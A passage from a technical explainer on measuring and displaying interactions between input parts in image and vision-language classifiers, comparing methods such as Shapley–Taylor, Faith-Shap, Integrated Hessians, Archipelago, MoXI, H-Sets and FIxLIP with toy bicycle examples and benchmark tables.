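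The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens proposed in 1999, averages a pair's interaction over all possible sets of other visible parts, much as a Shapley value averages over orders. For the two wheels, it averages 1 and −1 to give 0. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object that this suggests no pairwise interaction in a function that consists entirely of pairwise interaction. Their index gives each part its dividend, f(i) − f(∅), and divides the dividend of every larger group equally among the pairs it contains. Each of the three pairs, including the wheels, then gets 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and together they account for the full output of 1.

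*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead fits a number to each part and each pair, so that the sum of the numbers for the parts and pairs in S is as close as possible to f(S) across all sets S. The fit uses the same weights as Kernel SHAP and must match f exactly on the full and the empty picture.

An example from Dhamdhere and colleagues shows the differences. Each of three parts adds 1 to the output, and all three together add a further 3, so the output is 1 with one part visible, 2 with two and 6 with three.

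| Measure | Each part | Each pair | All three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values with Shapley interaction index | 2 | 1.5 | not reported | 10.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 1 | 1 | not reported | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.5 | 1.5 | not reported | 6 |

Only the dividends show that the extra 3 needs all three parts. The Shapley interaction index lacks completeness, so its values add up to more than the output. Shapley–Taylor predicts the correct output when one part is visible, but predicts 3 instead of 2 when two are visible. Faith-Shap spreads the error over both cases, predicting 0.5 instead of 1 for one visible part and 2.5 instead of 2 for two.

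No calculation can settle which index is right. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) explains that the conditions that single out the Shapley value leave many interaction indices possible. Each index needs an extra condition to make it unique, and researchers disagree about which condition is natural. Tsai and colleagues criticise Shapley–Taylor using a function of 11 parts. Its output is 0 when at most one part is visible, and otherwise the number of visible parts minus 0.2 for every visible pair. The output climbs to 3 with five parts and falls back to 0 with all eleven. Shapley–Taylor gives 0 to every part and every pair, even though the output changes as parts are added. Faith-Shap gives each part 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 per part and −0.2 per pair in the function.

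### Second derivatives

Masking requires running the classifier separately for every pair. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, estimated that sampling the Shapley interaction index for all pairs of 500 inputs would take about 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples, even on a small network. Derivatives are much faster because a graphics processor can compute them for many pairs at once.

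The joint effect of two inputs can be measured with the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j, which is the rate at which the gradient for one input changes as the other input changes. The Hessian is the table of these values for all pairs of inputs. For the product x₁ × x₂, a smooth version of AND, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, the same as the interaction from masking. *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (Lerman, Venuto and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea from single inputs to regions of a picture. Its method, Taylor-CAM, measures how the Grad-CAM importance of one region changes with the features of another. The motivating example is a self-driving car at a yield sign, which means "stop" if another car is passing and "go" if the road is empty.

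Unfortunately, the Hessian of most convolutional classifiers is zero almost everywhere. These classifiers set negative responses to zero, a step called ReLU, so their raw scores consist of flat pieces joined at creases. The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) from the previous section has this shape. Its gradient is constant on either side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, so its second derivative is zero on both sides and the interaction occurs only along the line.

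*SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) points out that averaging the Hessian over many nearby points doesn't help, because randomly chosen points almost never land exactly on a crease between the network's linear pieces. The Hessian of the probability is usually not zero, but for a ReLU network all of that curvature comes from the softmax.

Saturation causes the same trouble in smooth networks. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on exclusive or (XOR), where the output is high if exactly one of two inputs is on. The output is flat around all four combinations of inputs, so the Hessian is zero at each of them. Their solution, Integrated Hessians, applies Integrated Gradients twice. The credit of input i is itself a function of the picture, so a second application can divide that credit among all the inputs. For two different inputs, this gives

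Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ

where x′ is the baseline. In a ReLU network, they first replace every ReLU with SoftPlus, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx)), which rounds off the corner. (This β is a fixed setting that controls the rounding, not the variable in the integral.) The network needs no retraining. On the XOR network, Integrated Gradients gave identical credits when both inputs were on and when both were off. Integrated Hessians distinguished the two cases by finding a negative interaction when both were on.

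The method satisfies completeness, but it doesn't cleanly separate interactions from individual effects. For x₁ × x₂ with a baseline of zero, the double integral assigns 1/4 of the product to x₁ with x₂ and 1/4 to x₂ with x₁. It assigns the remaining 1/2 to the inputs as individual effects, although neither has any effect alone. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) gives the example of x₁ + x₁x₂², where the method counts 5/9 of the interaction term as individual effects. The Harsanyi dividend assigns the whole interaction term to the pair.

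SmoothHess smooths the output of the network instead of its neurons. It replaces f(x) with the average of f over copies of the picture with random noise added, and takes the Hessian of that average. The result is not zero, because moving the picture changes how many of the noisy copies fall on each side of a crease. Torop and colleagues prove that gradients alone are enough to estimate it. For noise δ with standard deviation σ in every input,

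H_ij ≈ average of δ_i × ∂f(x + δ)/∂x_j, divided by σ²

If copies with a higher x_i tend to have a steeper gradient for x_j, the interaction is positive.

The measured interaction depends on the amount of noise, σ. At the point (1, 1), the smoothed version of min(1, x₁ + x₂) has a mixed derivative of −0.21 when σ is 0.5, which correctly marks the inputs as substitutes. When σ is 0.1, noisy samples almost never reach the crease at x₁ + x₂ = 1, and the derivative is practically zero. SoftPlus also requires a choice of smoothing, and its effect is harder to predict because it acts on every neuron. Torop and colleagues compared SmoothHess with SoftPlus on a toy network, at a point surrounded by four regions with interactions of 5, 3, 12 and −10. SmoothHess returned roughly their average, 2.5, at all but the lowest noise levels, while SoftPlus matched that average only within a narrow range of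 settings.

### Two ways to get −1

The OR classifier's interaction is −1 because either wheel can replace the other, but a different mechanism can give the same number. Suppose a classifier recognises a bicycle by its wheel unless it also sees an engine, which indicates a motorcycle. The output for "bicycle" is 1 with the wheel alone and 0 with the engine alone, both or neither, so the interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. A reader who sees only the −1 can't tell whether the two parts provide redundant evidence or one cancels the evidence from the other.

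Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, resolves this by looking at three effects for each input. The standalone effect is what the input adds when everything else is missing, and the in-context effect is what it adds to everything else. The interaction is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect. The third quantity is what the remaining inputs achieve without it. Applied to the wheel in each of the four imaginary classifiers, the scheme gives these labels:

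| Classifier | Standalone effect | In-context effect | Effect of the rest | Interaction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wheels needed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | amplified |
| Either wheel enough | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | redundant |
| Wheels add up | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | standalone |
| Engine cancels wheel | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | gated |

An input is redundant if the other inputs can reproduce at least half of the effect it has lost, and gated if they can't. It is reversed if its effect changes direction in context, and inactive if its effect is negligible. Each label describes a single input, so two members of a pair can get different labels. The engine is "amplified" because it has no effect alone and an effect of −1 in context.

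Oh tested the labels on models trained on functions with a known structure. A rule based only on an input's own effect and its Shapley interaction with its partner never separated redundant inputs from gated ones. The taxonomy identified 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated ones. Shapley interactions did about as well as the taxonomy once Oh added the credit of the remaining inputs. The improvement therefore comes from including the effect of the remaining inputs, whichever method is used to estimate it. On real data, about half of the pairs of inputs with nearly equal Shapley values had different labels.

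All of these tests used tabular data, such as insurance records. In a photograph, a small patch shown alone against a grey background would probably change the classifier's output very little, so the standalone effect should be more informative for large segments than for single patches.

### Do trained networks have only a few interactions?

A team led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University argues that the huge number of possible dividends is not a problem in practice, because a well-trained network has only a few large ones on any one input and the rest are close to zero. If so, a short list of groups of parts could describe the network's output for every possible masking.

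In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) tested this on networks that classify images, 3D shapes and tabular data. The image tasks were simple, such as deciding whether a digit is a 3 or whether a face has eyeglasses. They measured the output in log-odds and counted a dividend as salient if it exceeded 5% of the largest one. Each input had about 20 to 80 salient dividends.

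Ren and colleagues prove that salient dividends must be few under three conditions. First, groups above a fixed size must have no dividend. Second, the average output must rise as more parts become visible. The rise has to hold only on average, so the ladybug that became an "eft" when more pixels appeared does not contradict it. Third, when the number of visible parts falls from m to m′, the average output must keep at least a fraction (m′/m)^p of its value for some constant p. With p = 1.5, hiding half the parts must leave at least 35% of the average output. The number of salient dividends is then at most roughly a power of the number of parts, as long as positive and negative dividends don't almost cancel.

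The group checked these conditions on three language models from 2022 and 2023, using ten words from each text. The average output rose steadily in 85% to 90% of the texts, and p was between 0.9 and 1.5. The models had about 30 to 50 salient dividends on average, out of a possible 1,024. These results support the claim for short lists of words, but they provide little evidence about a photograph with 196 patches. Even for ten words, 50 dividends make a long explanation, with five numbers per word.

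Ren and colleagues also describe cases where the claim fails. Suppose a classifier recognises the sky if any one of ten patches is blue. The rule is simple, but all 1,023 non-empty groups of patches have a dividend of either 1 or −1. To deal with such cases, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, add a second kind of interaction, which takes effect if at least one member of the group is visible:

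I_OR(S) = −Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|L|} f(N without L)

N is the set of all parts, and S must not be empty. The OR bicycle classifier then has one OR interaction, equal to 1, instead of three dividends, and the sky has one OR interaction instead of 1,023 dividends.

When both AND and OR interactions are allowed, an output no longer has a unique explanation, because any f can be split into an AND portion and an OR portion in infinitely many ways. The method picks the split with the smallest sum of absolute interactions. It can also let the explanation differ slightly from the true outputs to shorten the list of interactions. The list is therefore sparse partly because the method searches for a sparse one. The plain Harsanyi dividends are cleaner evidence of sparsity because they are computed without such a search.

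Like the credits of single parts, dividends depend on the baseline. For the product x₁ × x₂, the interaction drops from 1 to 0 if the baseline already contains x₁. In experiments on trained networks, Li and Zhang used the dataset's average value as the baseline for faces and black for digits. The group has also used sparsity as a criterion for choosing baselines, which makes it harder to treat sparsity as a discovery about the network.

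Large groups are especially sensitive to masking artefacts because their dividends combine many outputs. The dividend of a ten-part group adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if each output contains an independent random error of 0.01, the dividend has a typical error of 0.32.

It is hard to tell whether a large dividend means anything, because every function, including an untrained network, has dividends that add up to its output. Li and Zhang acknowledge that the dividends might be "just a mathematical transformation", so they checked whether the same groups recur across inputs and networks. A list of 30 to 100 groups covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient dividends across inputs of the same class. Between 50% and 95% of one network's salient groups were also salient in another network trained for the same task, compared with less than 5% for randomly chosen groups.

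The dividends also changed in sensible ways when the training data changed. Wrong labels made them less consistent across inputs. When Li and Zhang coloured all birds blue and all backgrounds red, networks trained on these pictures had much weaker interactions between patches, as one would expect if colour alone was enough. These results make it unlikely that the dividends are arbitrary, but they do not establish that a person would recognise the groups as concepts. Li and Zhang also do not claim that interactions are an essential explanation of a network.

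### The cost of an exact answer

A 7 by 7 grid divides a picture into 49 patches, which have 2^49 subsets, or about 560 trillion. Running the classifier on every subset would take nearly 18,000 years at 1,000 masked pictures per second. Computing the dividend of one chosen pair takes only four runs, and a group of ten takes 1,024. Most of the computation is needed because the groups that matter aren't known in advance, or because a pair's interaction is averaged over the possible sets of other visible patches.

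Measuring each pair only in the intact picture saves time. It takes one run with nothing hidden, 49 with one patch hidden and 1,176 with two hidden. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) applied a pairwise measure of this kind to image classifiers and found that pixels near the edge of an object interacted less with their neighbours than other pixels did. Because that measure discards the sign, it cannot distinguish parts that need each other from parts that can replace each other. Measuring only in the intact picture also misses how an interaction changes when other parts are hidden. In the any-two-of-three bicycle, for example, it gives the wheels' interaction of −1 with the frame visible but misses their interaction of 1 with the frame hidden.

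Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest either sampling random orders or first selecting the parts with the most individual credit and measuring interactions only among those. Selecting by individual credit can miss parts that interact. In an XOR classifier with both parts visible, each part has a Shapley value of 0 but the pair has an interaction of −2, so this approach would discard both parts without measuring their interaction. Search algorithms such as MoXI and H-Sets use other methods to select which groups to test.

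## How are groups of parts that act together found and drawn?

An image has too many sets of parts to test them all, so an algorithm that looks for interacting groups needs a rule for choosing which sets to test. Every rule that researchers have tried misses some kinds of group. The algorithm also needs a way to show the groups it finds, which is harder than colouring a heatmap because a group is a relation between parts.

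### Testing pairs and merging them

If several parts interact as a group, every pair within the group interacts too. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use this fact to build groups from pairs. Their algorithm, Archipelago, has four steps:

1. Divide the picture into superpixels.
2. For every pair of superpixels, measure the interaction twice, once with the rest of the picture visible and once with the rest blacked out. Square the two values and average them.
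3. Take the pairs with the highest averages, for instance the top five, and merge any pairs that share a superpixel.
4. Score each group by showing it alone and computing f(group) − f(∅).

With 49 superpixels, the second step takes 2,452 runs of the classifier, twice as many as measuring every pair in the intact picture only.

In the any-two-of-three bicycle, the wheels' interactions of 1 and −1 cancel out in the Shapley interaction index, but Archipelago averages their squares and gets 1. The other two pairs also get 1, so Archipelago merges all three parts into one group with a score of 1.

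Squaring also discards the sign, so Archipelago returns the same result for the AND and OR classifiers, one group containing both wheels with a score of 1. It distinguishes the adding classifier from these by leaving the wheels separate, with a score of 1/2 each. For an XOR classifier with both parts visible, it groups the parts but scores the group 0, because the output is the same with both parts as with neither.

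Tsang and colleagues did not use the interaction itself as the score because, they argue, people would misread it. In a negative film review, "bad" and "awful" both push the classifier towards "negative". Because the two words overlap in meaning, their joint effect is weaker than the sum of their separate effects, so their interaction has the opposite sign. A reader who sees a positive number next to "bad, awful" will probably conclude that the words pushed the classifier towards "positive".

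Merging can make groups too large. If the frame interacts with a wheel and also with the saddle, Archipelago puts all three in one group, even if they have no three-way interaction.

The evidence for the search comes from two experiments. In the first, Tsang and colleagues planted interactions in four artificial functions of 40 inputs. Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly in all four, while the Shapley interaction index did so in one and was at chance level in the other three. However, they had designed the functions around interactions that appear in the two contexts Archipelago tests. The second experiment checked whether two contexts are enough, using 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet classifier. Adding a third, random context changed the list of top pairs much less than adding the second had.

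Archipelago's scoring rule was tested separately, on objects that people had outlined in photographs. The test measured how well an object's score predicted whether it belonged to the class that the classifier had chosen. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Archipelago's rule reached 0.919, compared with 0.786 for Integrated Gradients and 0.626 for the Shapley–Taylor index. The comparison covers only the highest and lowest tenth of each method's scores, and it measures agreement with human labels. A high result therefore shows that the scores are plausible, but not that they are faithful to how the classifier decides.

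### Revealing the best patch next

Archipelago lists groups without asking how many of them the classifier needs. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, look instead for the set of k patches that gives the highest confidence when all other patches are missing. Finding the best set exactly is infeasible in general, so their algorithm, MoXI, builds it greedily:

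1. Run the classifier on each patch alone and keep the patch that gives the highest confidence.
2. Add each remaining patch in turn to those already kept, run the classifier again, and keep the best addition.
3. Repeat the second step until the classifier returns the correct class.

The method is simple, but it takes interactions into account. If S is the set of patches kept so far, the gain from adding patch b is

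f(S with b) − f(S) = [f(b) − f(∅)] + [f(S with b) − f(S) − f(b) + f(∅)]

The first bracket is the effect of b alone. The second is the interaction between b and the set S, treated as a single part. A patch that repeats information already in S interacts negatively with S, so the algorithm skips that patch.

Four tiles numbered 9, 9, 3 and 1 show how the greedy algorithm differs from ranking tiles by individual credit. Suppose the reward is the sum of the distinct visible numbers. The Shapley values are 4.5 for each 9, 3 for the 3 and 1 for the 1, so choosing the two highest-ranked tiles gives 9 and 9, with a reward of 9. The greedy algorithm also starts with a 9. The second 9 would add 9 on its own, but its interaction with the first is −9, so its gain is 0. The algorithm therefore picks the 3, which has a gain of 3 and brings the reward to 12.

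Sumiyasu and colleagues tested MoXI on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a small vision transformer, removing the hidden patches altogether. With only the 4% of patches that MoXI chose, about eight out of 196, the classifier was right on 90% of the photographs. Accuracy was 25% with patches chosen by estimated Shapley values, 4% with attention rollout and 2% with Grad-CAM. MoXI takes 1,540 runs of the classifier to find eight patches and 19,306 to rank all 196.

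The test favours MoXI because MoXI chooses patches by checking the classifier's confidence on masked pictures, and the test measures the same classifier's accuracy on those pictures. Grad-CAM was not designed to find the smallest set of patches that preserves the class. The result still shows that eight patches are usually enough for this classifier, and that choosing them by their individual credits works poorly.

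MoXI can also run in reverse, starting from the intact picture and removing the patch that lowers the confidence most. Removing 10% of the patches in this order reduced accuracy to 16%, while removing the top 10% according to Grad-CAM or attention rollout left it at about 79%. Accuracy also fell fastest with MoXI's order when the patches were covered with noise or fog instead of a mask. This is somewhat stronger evidence, because MoXI had not used noise or fog to choose the patches.

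The two directions can select different patches. For a photograph of a duck on the sea, building up the picture selected patches of both the duck and the water, while taking it apart selected only the duck. The bicycle classifiers suggest that this happens because the parts needed to produce a class can differ from those whose removal eliminates it. The OR classifier needs only one wheel to predict the class, but both must be removed before it stops predicting it. The AND classifier needs both wheels, so removing either one is enough.

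The greedy search can overlook parts that affect the output only in combination. If a classifier needs both wheels, neither wheel raises the output in the first step, so the search does not favour starting with one. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) addresses this by adding two or three patches at a time. Its method, VX-CODE, explains object detectors, which draw a box around each object as well as naming it. In a photograph of a mug, adding single patches missed the rim and the handle, but adding pairs or triples found them early.

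Yamauchi and colleagues measured how quickly the original detection returned as patches appeared, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average benefit of combining patches was small. For the DETR detector, the score rose from 0.904 with single patches to 0.909 with triples. It rose more, from 0.707 to 0.738, for objects that the detector had named wrongly. Trying every pair took 768 seconds per object. They cut this to 96 seconds without lowering the score by combining only the 30 patches with the largest individual effects and switching back to single patches after the first tenth. In principle, this shortcut brings back the original weakness, since a patch that has no effect alone may not be among the 30.

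### Growing groups from single pixels

Patches and superpixels fix the boundaries of the parts in advance. Working with individual pixels avoids this, but a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 input values and so about 11 billion pairs. In 2019, Singla and colleagues introduced context-aware explanations, which avoid testing each pair by searching for one change to many pixels that has a large effect on the output. The first-order version, CAFO, predicts this effect from the gradient, and the second-order version, CASO, also uses the Hessian.

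*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) compared CAFO and CASO on four convolutional networks and two sets of photographs. Their faithfulness scores were the same to two decimal places in all eight comparisons, but CASO took between 13 and 120 times as long. The scores probably match because most of these networks have no curvature except in the softmax, which is almost flat when the classifier is confident.

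Their own method, H-Sets, uses the Hessian to find groups but not to score them:

1. A general-purpose segmentation model, Segment Anything, divides the picture into segments.
2. Integrated Gradients picks the pixel with the highest credit inside the segments as a starting point.
3. The method computes the mixed second derivative of the class score for this pixel and every other pixel. Pixels above a threshold of 0.5 join the group. If the group has room for more, the search continues from the new members.
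4. The method sets aside the segment it started from and repeats the search until it has five groups, each with at most 2,000 members for ImageNet.
5. It scores each group and adds all the groups together into one map.

As in Integrated Hessians, the network's ReLUs must be replaced with a smooth function so that the second derivatives exist. Mehrotra and colleagues found SoftPlus noisy and used a different function. They say the segments keep each group within one region, but in their published pseudocode the segments affect only where the groups start.

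The table shows faithfulness scores from ROAD, a test that replaces the highest-ranked pixels with estimates from their surroundings and measures how much accuracy falls. Higher scores are better. The last two columns show scores for H-Sets with one step changed, either by leaving out the segments or by starting from random pixels within them.

| Pictures and network | Integrated Gradients | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets | H-Sets, no segments | H-Sets, random start |
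|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Birds, VGG | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Birds, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
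| Birds, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Birds, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

H-Sets has the highest score of the four methods in every row. On ImageNet, leaving out the segments lowers its score from 0.26 to 0.18 for ResNet, but changes it by at most 0.01 for the other three networks. The segments help more on the bird photographs, except with MobileNet.

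The choice of starting pixels affects the faithfulness score of H-Sets more than the threshold for the second derivative does. With random starting pixels, H-Sets does worse than plain Integrated Gradients on three of the four bird networks. Much of its faithfulness therefore seems to come from Integrated Gradients, which doesn't measure interactions. Changing the threshold between 0.1 and 0.8 moved the score only between 0.37 and 0.41, with no clear trend. Mehrotra and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the strength of the interactions has little effect on the score. Growing equally large groups around the same starting pixels without using second derivatives would help decide between these interpretations.

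H-Sets also produces concentrated maps. On a sparsity scale where 1 means all the credit falls on very few pixels, it scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on ImageNet and between 0.89 and 0.93 on the bird images. It scored highest in five of the eight comparisons and tied with Archipelago in one, and MoXI scored highest in the other two. Much of this sparsity comes from the limit on group size, as sparsity fell from 0.99 to 0.85 when the limit rose from 250 to 5,000 members. The smallest groups also had the highest faithfulness score, 0.42, compared with 0.37 for the largest. Using nine groups instead of one raised faithfulness by at most 0.02 on ImageNet.

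Using segments could push the map towards whole objects even if the classifier uses something else. To test this, Mehrotra and colleagues trained a digit classifier on pictures in which a small decoy patch revealed the digit, and H-Sets marked the decoy. H-Sets takes 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 8 to 14 for Archipelago and a fraction of a second for Integrated Gradients. Mehrotra and colleagues have not yet adapted it to vision transformers.

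### What H-Sets leaves out

H-Sets aims to show groups of pixels whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, but it finds only some of them. Its search keeps second derivatives above a positive threshold, so it finds parts that are needed together and misses parts that can replace each other. In smooth versions of the three bicycle classifiers, the mixed derivative is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the adding classifier. H-Sets would therefore group the wheels only for AND and would treat OR like the adding classifier.

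The scores do not make up for this. To score a group, H-Sets samples subsets of its pixels. For each subset, it takes the slope of the output in the direction that changes only those pixels from the baseline to their values in the picture. It averages the absolute value of this slope along the line from baseline to picture, then sums these averages over the subsets. Mehrotra and colleagues present the sum as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend. But the dividend removes individual effects by adding the values of some subsets and subtracting those of others, and their formula only adds.

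In the bicycle example, let the outputs be x₁x₂ for AND, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for OR and (x₁ + x₂)/2 for the adding classifier. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the average slope for each wheel is 1/2 in all three cases, so each wheel alone contributes 0.5. The pair contributes (0.5 + 0.5)/√2 = 0.71, because the formula scales every direction to length 1. The total is therefore 1.71 for all three classifiers, although the pair's Harsanyi dividend is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the adding classifier.

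The scores are sums of absolute values, so they are never negative and cannot show that a group is redundant or is evidence against the class. The last step adds the five groups into one map, so a viewer can see which pixels belong to some group but not which belong together. An easy fix would be to give each group its own colour.

Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, separate the two kinds of interaction. Their network predicts, for example, a film's genre from its poster and plot summary. They trained the layer that combines patches and words so that one component specialises in pairs that need each other and another in pairs that can replace each other. This gives a separate list for each kind, but explaining an existing classifier requires training a new layer.

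To score how well two parts can replace each other, they compare three gains over the same partly hidden input: the larger of the two individual gains, g_max, the gain from both together, g_both, and the distance between them. Averaged over several such inputs, the score is

redundancy = average of max(0, min(g_both, g_max)) / (1 + average of |g_both − g_max|)

With everything else hidden, the OR bicycle gets 1, the AND bicycle gets 0 and the adding bicycle gets 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. A wheel and an engine that cancels it get 0, so the score separates redundancy from cancellation, which the interaction alone cannot do. But a pair also gets the full score of 1 if one part has a gain of 1 and the other does nothing, because g_max and g_both are then both 1. Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by considering only parts that already have high individual credit.

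### Linking patches to words

Interactions are especially important for vision-language encoders such as CLIP. These models score how well a picture matches a text, and can act as classifiers by comparing a picture with the name of each class. A heatmap can mark the patches and words that raised the score, but it can't show which patch goes with which word.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, treat patches and words alike as parts. Their method, FIxLIP, gives every part and every pair a number, so that the sum

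g(S) = e₀ + Σ e_i + Σ e_ij

over the parts and pairs in S is close to the model's output f(S). It chooses the numbers that minimise the average squared error over random masks, in which each part is visible with probability p. The resulting pair values are called weighted Banzhaf interactions. Setting p to 0.7 favours masks that leave most of the input intact, where the model is on more familiar ground. The weights of Kernel SHAP, by contrast, put as much emphasis on nearly empty inputs as on nearly complete ones.

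Because each part is shown or masked independently of the others, the method can mask pictures and texts separately. CLIP also encodes the two separately before comparing them, so encoding 1,000 masked pictures and 1,000 masked texts gives a million values of f with only 2,000 encodings. This made running the model more than 20 times faster and the whole explanation about five times faster. But 196 patches and 30 word tokens still form 25,425 pairs. For larger models, Baniecki and colleagues keep only the 72 parts with the highest individual credit, which leaves 2,556 pairs. Like the shortcut in VX-CODE, this can discard parts that matter only together.

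The FIxLIP paper tested its method on collages of four ImageNet photographs, each paired with a text naming one to four of the objects. The score is the share of total interaction strength that has the expected sign, which is positive between a word and its own photograph and negative between a word and the other photographs. With four named objects, FIxLIP with p = 0.7 scored 0.85, Shapley values scored 0.37, and Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based heatmap method, scored 0.28. With one named object, the scores were 0.83, 0.70 and 0.68 respectively. Heatmaps inevitably fail this test as the number of named objects grows, because they give a patch the same credit for every word.

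XCLIP, which measures only interactions between patches and words, was even better at linking words to objects when there were four objects, scoring 0.92. But it was poor at predicting how the model's match score would change as parts disappeared, probably because it omits individual effects and interactions within the picture or within the text.

The links can reveal mistakes that a heatmap would miss. In one example, the strongest interaction was between "doll" in the text and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". A heatmap would have marked both without showing that the model had matched them.

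### Ways of drawing a group

Researchers have drawn groups in several ways, each of which leaves something out.

| Display | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines, one colour per group | Which parts belong together | Overlapping groups and the sign of each interaction |
| Colours for the order of selection | One set of parts and how early each entered it | Which members of the set interact |
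| Lines between parts | The sign and strength of each pair | Whether three linked parts act as a trio |
| Matrix with a row and a column for each part | All pairs and all individual effects | Where the parts are in the picture |
| Heatmap for one selected part | Where its partners are | Interactions among the other parts |
| One heatmap for everything | Where the evidence is | All grouping |

Tsang and colleagues drew coloured outlines on chest X-rays that a classifier had labelled as showing COVID-19. The outlines often enclosed the large blood vessels near the heart, and most of the regions enclosing these vessels were interacting groups. Outlines suit Archipelago because its groups never overlap. They would work poorly for showing the three pairs in the any-two-of-three bicycle separately, because each part belongs to two pairs.

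MoXI colours each patch by when the algorithm selected it, with the earliest in red. The result looks like an ordinary heatmap, but a missing patch may be just as informative as one that appears, if the algorithm had already selected a patch with the same information. In the tile example, the second 9 would be missing.

Lines between parts are the most direct way to show pairs. Baniecki and colleagues draw positive interactions in red and negative ones in blue, and make the lines thicker and more opaque for stronger interactions. Only the strongest interactions can appear, because thousands of lines would cover the picture. The blue lines are easy to misread. The wheels of the OR bicycle have an interaction of −1, so a blue line joins them, even though both wheels are evidence for "bicycle". Tsang and colleagues' objection to using interactions as scores applies here too. Colouring each part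 by its individual effect, as Baniecki and colleagues do, reduces the confusion, since both wheels would then be red with a blue line between them.

A matrix can show every pair of parts, but 196 patches and 30 words need a grid of 226 by 226 cells, and neighbouring cells may not represent neighbouring places in the image. Selecting one part and drawing its interactions as a heatmap on the image preserves these locations. In a photograph of a small elephant and a white bird, selecting the word "elephant" highlights the animal's body, and selecting the patch with the bird highlights the words "white" and "bird". The viewer has to know which part to select, so this works better on a screen than on paper.

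Larger groups need a different display. Baniecki and colleagues search for the set of parts, of a given size, whose individual effects and pair interactions add up to the highest total, and show only that set. Structured attention graphs instead show in one diagram several sets of parts that are each enough for the decision.

Any list of pair interactions can also be turned back into an ordinary heatmap. For weighted Banzhaf interactions, the credit of part i becomes

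e_i + p × Σ_j e_ij

With p = 0.5, each wheel gets 0 + 0.5 for AND, 1 − 0.5 for OR and 0.5 + 0 for the adding classifier. All three sums are 0.5, so the three bicycles are again identical, even though the method measured the interactions that distinguish them.

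## Which small sets of parts are enough for the decision?

MoXI adds patches until they restore the class, then stops. It therefore reports only one sufficient set, even when others exist, as with the OR bicycle, where either wheel is enough. A method that lists the alternatives needs a definition of "enough" and must keep searching after it finds the first set.

### Ninety percent of the confidence

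Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, define a minimal sufficient explanation as a set of patches S that meets two conditions:

f(S) ≥ 0.9 × f(N), and f(T) < 0.9 × f(N) for every smaller set T inside S

Here N is the set of all patches, and f is the confidence in the class that the classifier chose for the intact image. If that confidence was 0.8, S must reach 0.72 with everything else masked, and no smaller set within S may reach it. One minimal set can be larger than another. If patch A is enough alone, and B and C are enough together but not separately, then {A} and {B, C} are both minimal.

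The three bicycle classifiers have these sufficient sets:

| Classifier | Minimal sufficient explanations | Output after removing one wheel from a set |
|---|---|---|
| AND | {front, rear} | 0 |
| OR | {front} and {rear} | 0 |
| Adding | {front, rear} | 0.5 |

The list of sets distinguishes OR from the other two classifiers. AND and the adding classifier share a set, and differ only in how much of the output remains after removing a wheel from it. The sets also depend on the threshold. If half the original confidence were enough, the adding classifier would have the same two sets as OR.

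### Beam search over a grid

Shitole and colleagues divide the picture into a 7 by 7 grid. The 49 patches form far too many sets to test, so they use beam search, which grows several sets side by side. With a beam of three, it works as follows:

1. Rank the patches with an ordinary heatmap and start three sets, each containing one of the top three patches.
2. Extend each set in 15 ways, by adding each of the 15 highest-ranked patches that it does not yet contain.
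3. Run the classifier on all 45 extended sets, with the other patches masked, and keep the three with the highest confidence.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the sets qualify as minimal sufficient explanations.

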